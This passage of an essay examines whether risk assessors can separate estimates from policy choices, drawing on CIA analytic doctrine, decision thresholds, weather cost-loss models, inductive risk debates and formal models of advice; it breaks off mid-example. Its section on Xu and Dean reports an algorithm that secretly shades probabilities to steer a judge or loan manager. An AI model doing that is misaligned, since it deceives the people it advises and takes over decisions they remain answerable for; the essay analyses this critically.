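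Opportunity analysis stops here. If the analyst adds that Washington should ask for the fuel threat, the analysis becomes a recommendation. The threat is 25 percentage points more likely than the monitors to produce a ceasefire. Somebody has to decide whether that is worth lifting the sanctions and putting the hospitals at risk, and the analyst can't decide it from knowledge of the leader and his generals alone.

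The CIA (2001) made a similar distinction in its notes for analysts, first published between 1995 and 1997. One of the tips reads "Pointing is not choosing". Another suggests an "if, then" form: if American policy is to get from A to B, then these are the opportunities for moving forward and the dangers to avoid.

The "if, then" form leaves the decision to the official only when the official still has a real choice. If the analyst had found just one action that worked, or had not mentioned the hospitals, an official who wanted a ceasefire would have read the analysis as advice. The same notes list a "cost-benefit assessment of tactical alternatives" among the things officials may request. To write one in the ceasefire case, the analyst would have to weigh the hospitals against the chance of peace, and would need to get the weights from the official or make them up.

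An assessment tool would face the same difficulty, and would need a goal before it could look for opportunities. If it inferred the goal from the wording of a question, it could decide part of the policy without the user noticing. If the user asked how to get the leader to sign, for example, the tool might never assess whether the ceasefire would last.

Opportunity analysis can also lead analysts to overlook bad news, since an analyst looking for ways to reach a goal may not ask whether anyone can reach it. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, therefore wants analysts to give the full estimate first, including the obstacles, and to add the opportunities once they know that officials have heard it. He expects policymakers to take analysts more seriously about what the United States can't do if the same analysts also tell them what it can do.

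### The reviews of the 1990s and the fp21 critique

Davis's 2002 paper compares five reviews of American intelligence, four from 1996 and one from 1998. All five recommended more contact between analysts and policymakers. A task force of the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, found that military officers made good use of analysis but that civilian policymakers too often considered it unreliable, unhelpful or irrelevant. The task force wanted to reduce the separation between analysts and policymakers, and praised the British system, in which policy officials take part in every stage of an assessment, from writing to approval. That system departs further from Kent than anything Gates asked for, because it gives people with a policy to defend a say in what the analysis concludes.

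The Council on Foreign Relations' task force called irrelevance "arguably" a bigger problem than politicization. It wanted intelligence agencies to require a posting in a policy office before promoting anyone to their senior ranks. As safeguards, it suggested that intelligence leaders forcefully defend their analysts' independence and that separate teams analyse the most controversial questions.

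The Brown Commission, which Congress set up, reached much the same conclusion. It accepted that analysts who know a policymaker's preferences may conform to them, consciously or not. But it considered the problem manageable because several experts review almost every assessment, and not all of them know the policymaker's biases. This safeguard would work less well for the quick answers and private briefings that Blackwill valued.

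In 1998 the Rumsfeld Commission on the ballistic missile threat, which Congress also created, told senior policymakers that they had a duty to ask analysts probing questions. The National Strategy Information Center's working group made the most general claim, that the purpose of analysis is to help policymakers shape the future, "not to predict it". According to Davis, none of the five asked analysts to choose the policy.

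The five reviews were not independent of each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Two former intelligence chiefs sat on both the Twentieth Century Fund and the Council on Foreign Relations task forces. Wolfowitz served on both commissions. Davis belonged to the fifth group and also testified to the Brown Commission, which quoted with approval his remark that an analyst in no danger of being politicized "is probably not doing his job". The reviews still show that experienced people from both sides of the relationship shared these complaints. Davis thought the CIA had begun to adopt most of the recommendations by the early 1990s.

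Gomez (2023) revives the complaint in *Intelligence and Policymaking*, written for fp21, a group that campaigns for evidence-based foreign policy. Gomez, who worked in and around American intelligence for over 20 years, argues that separation made analysts objective but made their work less and less relevant to policy. Agencies choose many of their own topics, with little idea of who needs the answer, and send drafts through layers of review while events move on. During the Cold War, the agencies often had a near monopoly on information about closed societies. Policymakers can now get much of what they need from journalists, think tanks and their own foreign contacts, and analysts who are absent from policy discussions can't add to that information or correct it.

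Gomez wants to place analysts permanently in the offices of the policy officials they serve. Their home agencies would still control their appraisals and careers, and would train them not to advocate particular policies. At times he goes further and describes analysts and officials developing policy options together. But his main proposal keeps both of Kent's rules, since the analysts would neither work for the people who decide nor tell them what to choose.

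The evidence that intelligence is becoming irrelevant is mixed. Gomez himself cites a 2023 survey in which policymakers who use intelligence reported exceptionally high satisfaction with it, and more than 73% used it daily. They also wanted faster answers and more help in shaping policy. The survey leaves out officials who have given up on intelligence, so it may overstate how useful officials find it, but it is still evidence against the idea that separation has made analysts' work useless.

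Gomez also considers the fear of politicization exaggerated, and relies on the analysts' home agencies to protect them. That would help against an overbearing official in the office where they are posted, but it would not have helped Mike Collins in 2025, because the aide who reportedly pressed him to rethink the Venezuela assessment worked for the Director of National Intelligence.

### Common facts and borrowed analysts

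Kent replied that analysts who try to influence policy become one more policy voice. In his 1992 article, Davis values independent analysts because they give rival policymakers a "level playing field" when they compete for influence over the president. In the ceasefire example, the Defense Department might favour the fuel threat and the State Department the monitors. They can argue productively about hospitals and sanctions if both accept the analyst's estimates of 60% and 35%. If the analyst has campaigned for the fuel threat, State has a reason to doubt the 60% and will probably find another analyst with a lower figure. The president then has to settle a dispute about facts as well as one about aims.

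McLaughlin offers a psychological reason for the same restraint. People who make a policy have to work to make it succeed, which pushes them towards optimism. Someone without a stake in the policy therefore needs to look for signs of trouble, and an analyst who has recommended it already has some stake in it.

Private support from analysts can give an official an advantage over colleagues even when the analysts recommend nothing. Blackwill recalled a breakfast in Brussels when a senior State Department colleague looked through his morning cable with great interest and asked where it came from. Blackwill chose not to give him a clear answer. He had information about European politics that his colleague lacked, which could have helped him as much as an analyst's endorsement in the next argument between their offices. A department could gain the same advantage from an assessment tool that its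 rivals could not consult.

Davis proposed a compromise that would let analysts contribute to policy outside their analytic role. The CIA already lent some analysts to policy offices for a year or two, where they did the office's ordinary work and learned what it needed from intelligence. Davis suggested adding tours of a week or even a day, when drafting or carrying out a policy called for an analyst's expertise. Intelligence and policy leaders would have to make sure nobody passed off this work as an intelligence assessment.

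The label helps readers interpret the document, but it can't remove the author's stake in the policy afterwards. An analyst who spends a week helping to draft the ceasefire plan may later have to judge, back at the CIA, whether the plan is failing. Davis does not say who should make that judgement. A colleague who had no part in the drafting would be a sensible choice.

### What Directive 203 requires

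The rules now in force combine elements of both positions. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), governs analysis at all American intelligence agencies. One of its five main standards, independence from political consideration, forbids assessments shaped for "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint" and judgements influenced by a policy preference. The next, timeliness, requires analysts to deliver their work while customers can still act on it, and to keep track of customers' activities and schedules. A further standard, on relevance, calls for analysis that addresses "prospects, context, threats, or factors affecting opportunities for action".

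These demands are compatible. An official's plans can properly determine which question an analyst answers and by when, so long as they do not determine the answer. But the choice of question also matters. Gomez quotes Carmen Medina, a CIA officer who wrote in 2002 that analysts become less neutral the more they care about having an impact, because they choose topics, and aspects of topics, that interest their customers. Medina accepted this loss of neutrality as necessary for being useful. If officials ask only how to make a policy work, analysts can answer every question honestly and still rarely examine whether the policy is wise.

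The directive's wording is about advocacy and bias, and it does not expressly forbid recommendations, although the agencies tell the public that they make none. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) likewise leaves recommendations out of the analyst's main functions, which it lists as forming judgements, preparing forecasts and generating insights. The directive also does not require analysts to compare policies. Its standard on "analysis of alternatives" covers different explanations of events and different possible futures, but not the different actions the government might take.

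Intelligence Community Directive 203 is much more exact about probabilities than about opportunities. An analyst who writes "likely" must mean a chance of 55% to 80%, and may not combine a likelihood with a level of confidence in the same sentence. No comparable rule requires an analyst who points out an opportunity to give its costs or mention other actions that might work. An analyst who described the monitors and deliberately left out the fuel threat would violate the general duty to be objective, but a reader could not easily find out.

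## Whether a risk estimate can be separated from a choice

Under Directive 203, an analyst who writes "likely" must mean a particular range of odds, but need not explain how bad it would be to be wrong. Decision theory offers a justification for this omission that resembles Kent's division of knowledge between analysts and policymakers. An assessor may know how probable each outcome is but not how much it matters to the person choosing. Some arithmetic makes the argument more exact by showing how much worse off a person would be after following a recommendation that suits somebody else.

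### The decision threshold

Suppose an official can either take a precaution or go without. If the official takes it and the bad outcome was never going to happen, the needless caution costs c1. If the official goes without it and the bad outcome does happen, the loss is c2. Either correct choice counts as a loss of zero. When the probability of the bad outcome is p, taking the precaution has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c1, and going without has an expected loss of p × c2. These are equal when c1 = p × (c1 + c2), so the official should switch from one to the other at

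p* = c1 / (c1 + c2)

An official's decision threshold is the probability of a bad outcome above which that official prefers the cautious action. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) derives this threshold for a judge who has to jail a defendant or grant bail. The judge can mistakenly jail someone who would have caused no trouble, or release someone who then commits a crime or misses court. The worse the judge considers a mistaken release compared with a needless jailing, the lower the threshold.

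Suppose a tool gives a 30% chance that the river will flood a certain street this weekend, and two officials with buildings there have to decide whether to empty them. Official A runs the town archive. Emptying it unnecessarily would cost one unit of money, and leaving it full in a flood would cost four. Official B runs a depot full of traffic cones, where either mistake would cost one unit.

| | Decision threshold | Expected loss from emptying | Expected loss from waiting |
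|---|---|---|---|
| Official A (archive) | 1/(1 + 4) = 20% | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
| Official B (depot) | 1/(1 + 1) = 50% | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |

A should empty the archive and B should wait, although they agree about the river. If the tool recommends emptying because its maker had archives in mind, B loses 0.4 in expectation by following it. If it gives a recommendation suited to the depot, A loses 0.5. Both officials could use the probability alone to decide, as could a third whose stakes the maker had never considered.

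A probability is also easier to combine with what the user already knows. If B has noticed that the depot's drain is blocked, B might raise the 30% to 60% and start moving the cones. An instruction to wait would not have shown B how close the risk was to the level at which the cones should be moved.

A tool could still make a recommendation by asking the official for c1 and c2 and doing the calculation. It could also report the break-even point. At 30%, the precaution is worthwhile for anyone who thinks an unguarded flood is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless evacuation (0.7 divided by 0.3). This follows the "if, then" form in the CIA's notes for analysts and leaves the value judgement to the official. Many officials would struggle to make that judgement, particularly when c1 is money and c2 is lives, and a recommendation computed from a hastily chosen ratio might look more authoritative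 than it should. McLaughlin and Spiess go on to model how people who fear blame for overruling advice change their thresholds once they have received it, so Official B's threshold may also shift.

### The cost-loss model in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have used nearly the same rule since the 1960s. In their cost-loss model, a user can either buy protection, which costs C whether or not bad weather comes, or go unprotected and lose L if it does. Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain in *Decisions, decisions…!* that the user should buy protection when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. For example, if protection costs a tenth of the possible loss, the user should buy it when the chance of bad weather is above 10%.

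This is the decision threshold in different notation. Protecting when no flood comes wastes C, so c1 is C. Failing to protect when a flood comes loses L but saves C, the cost of protection, so c2 is L − C, and c1/(c1 + c2) equals C/L. C is 1 for both officials, while L is 5 for official A's archive and 2 for official B's depot, so the thresholds are again 20% and 50%.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, where Richardson worked, produces both kinds of forecast. Its high-resolution forecast is a single run of the weather model, which either predicts more than 5 mm of rain on a given day or does not. Its ensemble is a large set of runs, and the share of them that predict more than 5 mm serves as the probability of that much rain. Palmer and Richardson scored both kinds for Europe in the summer of 2014, using forecasts made four and six days ahead. A score of one meant that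 a user of the forecast did as well as someone with perfect foresight, and zero meant that the user did no better than someone who knew only how often such rain usually falls.

The ensemble was worth more than the single forecast at every ratio of cost to loss. For users with very high or very low ratios, the single forecast was worth nothing. This fits the threshold rule. A user with a ratio of 5% wants protection on a day with a 10% chance of rain, but a yes-or-no forecast for that day will usually be "no". A user with a ratio of 95% wants protection only when rain is nearly certain, and a "yes" does not provide that certainty.

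Like a recommendation, a yes-or-no forecast suits only users whose thresholds are close to the one built into it. The comparison is imperfect because the two forecasts differed in more than format. Attaching probabilities to the single forecast, based on its past errors, made it more valuable, though the ensemble still did better. The calculation also assumes that users know their ratio and always act on it. Real users may do neither, and then the advantage of a probability would be smaller than these scores suggest.

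### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

So far the assessor has produced a probability without making any value judgement. In the 1950s, philosophers of science disputed whether that is possible. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set aside the familiar points that scientists choose their own topics and have human biases, since opponents could reply that these lie outside scientific method. He argued instead from a premise he thought nobody could deny, that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, the scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

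Rudner compared a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. Anyone would want much better evidence that the drug was safe than that the buckles were sound. The threshold formula gives the same result. If passing a lethal drug is 99 times as bad as discarding a good one, the threshold is a 1% chance that the drug is lethal, so the scientist needs to be at least 99% sure it is safe before passing it. If the two possible mistakes about the buckles are equally bad, being 50% sure is enough. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had required themselves to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

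Philosophers now use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner's "strong enough" is an evidence threshold, the amount of evidence a person needs before accepting a hypothesis. The officials who raised or lowered the standard of proof for CIA analysts were trying to move the analysts' thresholds to suit a policy. If Rudner was right, the analysts could not have defended their own thresholds as purely factual.

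Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a veterinarian is deciding whether to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declares the batch either safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Adopting the strictest standard anyone could want does not help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake.

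Jeffrey's solution was to give both users a single probability and let each decide, as in the case of the archive and the depot. He presented this as an account of what science is for. He also allowed an alternative, in which the scientist makes a separate decision about the hypothesis for each user's problem. So his argument rules out one verdict for everybody, but it too leaves room for a tool that recommends after learning what is at stake.

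Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not the scientist's business to accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to get probabilities from evidence, and that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

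Jeffrey seems to be right about states of mind. A forecaster can be 30% confident of a flood without also believing that 30% is the one correct figure. But publishing a figure is an act, and somebody first has to decide that the work behind it is good enough. The maker of an assessment tool decides this when releasing it. A flood model that is accurate enough for pricing insurance on a car park may not be accurate enough for deciding whether to evacuate a hospital, so the maker can't tell whether the model is ready without some idea of what people will use it for.

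### Kent's words for odds

An embarrassing misunderstanding led Kent to a version of Jeffrey's position. In March 1951 his office published an estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. It said an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the members of his own board, who had all approved the wording. Their lowest odds were 20 to 80 and their highest were 80 to 20. He wondered whether, for five months, they had agreed only on the wording of their estimates.

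Kent drew up a chart with a colleague, Maxwell Foster. They first listed 11 phrases and assigned odds to them, but found the distinctions too fine for the evidence to support or for readers to follow. They then started from the numbers instead, and the final chart had five steps between certainty and impossibility.

| Kent's phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
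| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent reserved "possible" for important matters on which the analyst could not give odds, and he did not want anyone to modify it with words like "serious" or "distinct". He pointed out that it is possible for any horse in a race of ten to win, "even the one with three legs".

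The chart turns an estimate into something close to Jeffrey's single probability, which readers with different stakes can compare with their own thresholds. The phrase "serious possibility" did not allow this comparison. It also seems to have partly served as a recommendation, since "serious" suggests that the reader should do something about the danger but does not commit the writer to how large it is. Kent suspected that his colleagues chose such phrases partly to avoid responsibility for a definite judgement.

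Kent met resistance from colleagues he called the poets, who thought that writing about human affairs could convey only a general sense, and that numerical definitions gave language a false precision. He admitted the force of one of their arguments, that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer defines it. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by Wark that accompanied Kent's essay, found that respondents generally agreed on "probable" and its near equivalents but disagreed much more on other expressions. In a note later attached to the essay, the CIA conceded that Kent's efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail". The ranges in Directive 203, however, look very like a late success for him.

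Language models show some of the same variation in how they interpret probability words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports a test in which 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5, rated 11 expressions from 0 to 100, and compares the answers with a benchmark that pools 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. Their answers varied most for "possible", as people's do, and averaged about 51, against about 37 for people. Most models also gave "unlikely" a higher number than people do. The test presented the words without context, so it may not predict how a model would use them in a report on a particular river. But if an assessment tool calculated 51% and wrote "possible", many readers would infer a much lower figure, and printing the number would avoid the problem.

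Even a fixed scale does not remove every value judgement from the wording. Kent noted in a footnote that if there is a 30% chance of something important, the approved phrase, "unlikely", will probably sound much more dismissive than the writer intends. "A flood is unlikely" could lead official A, whose threshold is 20%, to the wrong decision. The chart also has no phrase for probabilities between about 12% and 20%, such as the river district's 13% chance of a flood. An analyst limited to the chart would have to round it down to "almost certainly not" or up to "probably not", and could hardly choose without considering which misreading would do more harm. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion partly on similar grounds, by examining the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. Using numbers instead of phrases greatly reduces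 the problem, since rounding 13.4% to 13% will rarely change anyone's decision.

### Choices made before the number exists

Rudner and Jeffrey both focused on the end of an inquiry, when the scientist has the evidence and must decide what to report. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas argued that inductive risk also affects how scientists choose methods and how they describe and interpret data. The people who use the final figure never see most of these choices, so the scientist cannot do as Jeffrey hoped and leave the value judgements to them.

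Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical's toxicologists, who fed dioxin to rats for two years and then looked for tumours. American regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times, for Dow, for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify some slides, so they voted and treated four votes out of seven as a consensus. The 1990 tumour count made dioxin look less dangerous, and Maine relaxed its rules.

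A pathologist who calls every borderline slide cancerous will exaggerate the danger and burden industry with unnecessary rules, while one who calls them all harmless will understate it and may leave the public exposed. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but here it could not fully work because rats on the higher doses had other liver damage that an expert would recognise. Douglas concludes that the pathologists should weigh the consequences of both errors.

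She allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but never to count as evidence that a claim is true. Those of Kent's estimators who reweighed the evidence because they disliked the conclusion it supported broke this rule. A pathologist who leans towards caution on an unclear slide does not break it, although a suspicious reader might find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

MacGillivray (2019) rejects the argument from inductive risk as a guide to regulating hazards. It argues that regulators mostly measure risks rather than test hypotheses. They estimate what each course of action would lead to, describe the uncertainty and then decide by explicit values. On this view, assessors should weigh evidence and choose models solely to match reality, and leave values to an open analysis of the decision.

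If four out of seven pathologists saw a tumour in a dioxin slide, the assessor could have recorded the split instead of a tumour and carried the doubt through to the final estimate, which would then have had a wider range. Much of what Douglas describes comes from forcing doubtful cases into yes or no too early, and a computer can keep track of far more unresolved doubts than a committee can. But it can't keep all of them open, and somebody still decides which studies to include, which explanations are too far-fetched to model and when to stop collecting data. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a single two-year cancer study with 200 rats, so whether to reduce the uncertainty further is also a decision about money and health.

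### What a bare estimate leaves open

Even if an assessor handles all doubtful evidence impeccably and reports only a probability, someone has still chosen which outcome to estimate. The chance that a river tops its levee differs from the chance that anyone drowns or that the hospital loses power. An official who sees only the first figure will tend to plan for flooded streets rather than for deaths or a power failure at the hospital.

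The period an estimate covers matters as much. A street with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years, if the years are independent. Both figures are accurate, but a buyer with a 30-year mortgage may well feel safer seeing only the 1% than seeing the 26%. Whoever designs the display chooses which figure the buyer sees.

A tool can also perfectly estimate the risk of every option it lists and still omit the best one, as the river district's tool may have omitted evacuation. An assessor can reduce this problem by asking users what they are deciding and what else they might do, which is the guidance Kent wanted. But a list of every conceivable action would be useless, so the assessor has to leave some out, and leaving one out because it seems politically hopeless or too expensive is a judgement about policy.

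An alarm is probably the hardest case. An official who consults a tool can compare its figure with a threshold, but a tool that monitors the river all night needs a rule for when to wake somebody. If the alarm sounds at 50%, official A sleeps through a 30% risk and loses 0.5 in expectation. If it sounds at 20%, it wakes official B for a risk that B would not act on. Even a tool that makes no recommendations needs an alarm level, and any level implies a ratio of c1 to c2. Letting each user set the level solves the problem for the archive and the depot, but not for a siren that the whole town hears.

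False alarms make it still harder to separate an estimate from a choice. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* sets out the fable as a cost-loss table. Running up the hill costs the villagers C, and ignoring a real wolf loses them L, part of the flock. If C is a hundredth of L, they should come even when only one cry in fifty is genuine. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. Real villagers stop coming after repeated false alarms, as the officials in Kent's lecture notes stopped heeding warnings. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes this loss of trust when it calculates what a forecast is worth. A boy who expected to lose trust this way might keep quiet about small risks so that people would believe him about large ones. He would then be choosing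 what to tell the villagers by its effect on their behaviour, rather than only reporting the odds.

### The American split of 1983

American regulators of toxic chemicals ran into the same difficulty. In the 1970s and early 1980s, industry and scientists accused agencies such as the EPA of mixing science with policy, and Congress asked for advice on whether a separate body should assess the risks. A National Academies committee, reporting in 1983, defined risk assessment as using the facts to describe the health effects of a hazard, and risk management as weighing the alternatives and choosing what to do. It wanted agencies to maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two, which resembles Kent's rule on output. But it rejected his rule on organisation and advised against moving the assessors into a separate body, because it expected them to become less responsive to regulators'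 needs and to have no better data than before.

The committee did not believe that the distinction would make assessments free of policy. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the same report, lists dozens of points where the science is inconclusive and the assessor has to choose between plausible assumptions. These choices include whether to count benign tumours the same as malignant ones, whether to report the best estimate or a cautious upper limit, and which groups of people should be the main targets for protection. In the committee's view, policy considerations "inevitably affect" some of these choices, even when a scientist makes them.

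One of its examples concerns a chemical that causes cancer in rats. Assessors wanted to know what dose would give cancer to one rat in a million. No experiment could measure this, so they extrapolated from higher doses with three mathematical models, which gave 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. A limit of one part per billion would be stricter than needed under the last model but more than 30 times too lax under the first. An assessor who reported only one of these figures would have largely decided the rule, even without recommending anything.

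The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and proposed making them in advance. Uniform guidelines would specify, for instance, which model to use when the evidence did not favour one, so that an agency could not pick cautious assumptions for the chemicals it wanted to regulate and relaxed ones for the rest. The agency would also state in each written assessment the basis for its choices. Rudner had asked for something similar when he wrote that objectivity lies at least in being precise about the value judgements in an inquiry. The maker of an assessment tool could do the same by publishing the default assumptions and letting users see how the estimate changes under others.

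A later National Academies committee reviewed the EPA's practice and concluded that the agency should keep the 1983 framework but make its assessments more useful for decisions. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (2008), the EPA had been working on its assessment of trichloroethylene, a chemical linked to cancer, since the 1980s and did not expect to finish until 2010. State and federal officials often had to act without a completed assessment. The committee wanted the agency to define a clear set of options at the start and involve decision-makers.

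## How advice and forecasts steer decisions in formal models

The decision threshold in the cost-loss model depends only on how bad each mistake would be, so a tool can change an official's choice only by changing the official's estimate of the risk. Economists and computer scientists have studied models in which this does not hold. In some, a recommendation changes the choice without changing anyone's beliefs about the facts. In others, a tool that gives only forecasts can steer the decision as well as one that makes recommendations.

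### When overruling advice has its own price

Official A runs the town archive. Emptying it needlessly is a loss of one unit, and leaving it full in a flood is a loss of four, so A should empty it when the chance of a flood exceeds 20%. Suppose the tool recommends emptying the archive, A leaves it full, and the street floods. A has lost the archive and must also explain to the council why A ignored the recommendation.

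McLaughlin and Spiess add this second loss to the threshold rule. In their model, a person who makes a mistake against advice bears an extra personal cost, d1 if the mistake was too cautious and d2 if it was too bold. The threshold then depends on the advice:

after "be cautious": c1 / (c1 + c2 + d2)

after "take the risk": (c1 + d1) / (c1 + c2 + d1)

They give two reasons to expect such costs. One is institutional, since a doctor who departs from accepted practice and harms a patient is more exposed to a malpractice suit. The other comes from prospect theory, which holds that people judge results against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. If the advice sets the reference point and losses count twice as much as gains, the extra costs equal the original ones. For A, this makes d1 = 1 and d2 = 4.

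| The tool's advice | A's threshold | If A thinks the risk is 15% | If A thinks it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/5 = 20% | Leaves it full | Empties it |
| Empty the archive | 1/9 = 11% | Empties it | Empties it |
| Leave it full | 2/6 = 33% | Leaves it full | Leaves it full |

A's estimates of 15% and 30% already account for whatever the advice reveals about the river. An official who still thinks the risk is 15% empties the archive anyway, at an expected cost to the town of 0.85, compared with 0.6 for leaving it full. Advice to leave it full does more damage at 30%, where it raises the expected cost from 0.7 to 1.2.

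A bad enough tool can therefore be worse than none. Suppose the tool picks its advice by tossing a coin, and A, knowing this, puts the risk at 15%. An official with no fear of blame would ignore the tool and lose nothing by having it. But A obeys whenever it recommends emptying, so the average loss rises from 0.6 to about 0.73. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that advice never raises the expected loss of someone who interprets it correctly and incurs no extra loss for overruling it. They also show that when people do incur that extra loss, there are situations in which every possible way of recommending does worse than giving no advice.

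The two extra penalties are probably unequal. A doctor may annoy an insurer by ordering an unnecessary test, but may end up in court for skipping a necessary one. Similarly, if a judge jails a harmless defendant, nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved outside. This would make advice to be cautious harder to overrule than advice to take the risk, and McLaughlin and Spiess find that, in most cases, a tool should then advise caution less often.

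They also show that the best advice generally differs from the decision the tool would make alone. In their simplest example, the tool and the person each hold half of the evidence. With A's costs, a tool deciding alone would choose caution whenever its half put the risk above 20%. A tool advising someone who has no fear of blame does best to recommend caution when its half puts the risk above 50%, whatever the costs of the two mistakes. The person can apply those costs, so the recommendation works best as a rough forecast, and a 50% threshold reveals the most about the tool's half of the evidence.

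### Why silence can help

McLaughlin and Spiess next let the tool answer "don't know", from which the person learns that the risk is somewhere in the middle. They assume that nobody gets blamed for a mistake when there was no advice to overrule. They prove that, with this option, some way of advising does at least as well as both the person alone and the tool alone.

In the model, if the person already sees the tool's probability, an explicit recommendation adds no information and can only distort the choice, so the designer should leave it out. This supports Kent's rule on output better than most of his own arguments do, because it applies even when the adviser is honest and shares the reader's values.

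But leaving out the recommendation may not be enough. A doctor who sees a high risk score and does not order a test may face the same awkward questions as one who overrules an explicit instruction. In another example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the tool and the person each have a reading between 0 and 100, and the true risk is the average of the two. Being too cautious and being too bold are equally bad, so the person should be cautious when the average exceeds 50. Suppose the tool's reading is 51. Its score is then 50.5%, the expected risk before the person's reading is known. The person takes this as advice to be cautious, and fear of blame makes being too bold twice as bad for them, which lowers their threshold for caution from 50% to 33%. They should be cautious only if their own reading is above 49, but they are cautious whenever it is above about 16, which is the wrong choice about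 a third of the time.

If the tool withholds its score when its reading is close to 50, the person assumes the reading is 50 and chooses caution when their own reading is above 50. That choice is wrong only when the person's own reading falls between 49 and 50. Withholding the score loses some information, but near the borderline that information is worth less than the harm disclosing it would do. Further from the borderline the information is worth more than the harm, so the tool should withhold its score only within a narrow band.

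This kind of silence goes further than Kent, who withheld recommendations but wanted analysts to give odds. The case for it depends entirely on people overreacting to scores. If they don't, silence deprives them of useful information, so a designer should measure the overreaction first. McLaughlin and Spiess offer a theory rather than a measurement, though they cite Alex Albright's study of Kentucky bail decisions as evidence that recommendations change how judges weigh risks. They also warn that people may draw conclusions from silence. If a tool is silent only when the news is bad, its users will soon learn to treat silence as bad news.

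The fear of blame can also improve decisions when the decision-maker's own priorities are the problem. Suppose A thinks a flooded archive is no worse than an afternoon wasted carrying boxes. A will then empty the archive only if the chance of a flood is above 50%, while the town would want it emptied above 20%. If advice to empty the archive makes a flood twice as bad for A when A has left it full, A's threshold falls to 33%. The town is better off, but it has used the tool to impose its priorities on the official who is supposed to decide.

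### Advice shaded to fit the reader

A tool could do this deliberately. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) studies an algorithm that has learned how a particular person responds to its figures and adjusts them to steer that person toward a particular decision. In one example, a loan manager, like many people, treats high probabilities as lower than they are. When the algorithm reports an 80% chance that an applicant will repay, the manager acts as if it were 67%, so the algorithm reports 94% to get the manager to act as if it were 80%.

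In another example, a judge is more lenient to women. The algorithm's target is the same decision for a man and a woman, 0.4 on a scale from harsh to lenient, so it gives the judge 0.64 for the man and 0.27 for the woman. Many people would approve of the result, and some would approve of the method. But the judge believes that the figures describe only the defendants, when they also depend on the judge's own leniency toward women.

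Xu and Dean prove that such an algorithm has full control whenever some figure would lead the person to make the target decision. It can learn the person's habits from past decisions, even those made while it had to report truthfully. In their main example, it mostly needs cases that looked alike to the person but received different scores. These results assume that the algorithm already has the right decision and that the person has no information of their own. A real judge hears the defendant speak, which should make control harder.

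The 94% figure satisfies Kent's rule on output because it is a probability with no recommendation attached. But it fails the more basic requirement that a judgement be accurate, which a bank could discover by checking how many applicants rated at 94% repay their loans.

People who realise what is happening can also resist. In Xu and Dean's model, a judge who works out the algorithm's formula can recover the true figure and be lenient again. The algorithm then shades its figures further and the judge corrects for that too, until nearly every defendant gets a zero. If both sides' strategies account for this from the start, the algorithm can convey only broad ranges. The ranges get broader as the two sides' aims diverge, until every defendant gets the same message. Kent predicted something close to this for estimators who put influence first.

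Xu and Dean also worry about "accountability laundering", in which an algorithm's designer secretly determines the decisions while the judge remains answerable for them. With an openly stated recommendation, the public could at least see where the pressure came from.

### Forecasts that nobody tests

Checking forecasts against results is the obvious protection against shading. It can backfire when the forecasts decide which results anyone sees.

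Suppose the river district has to free a jammed sluice gate before a storm and has time to try only one of two methods. Method A has a 50% chance of working and method B has a 10% chance, and a forecaster knows both probabilities. The district will try whichever method the forecaster gives the higher probability, then score the forecast for that method by its squared error, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better.

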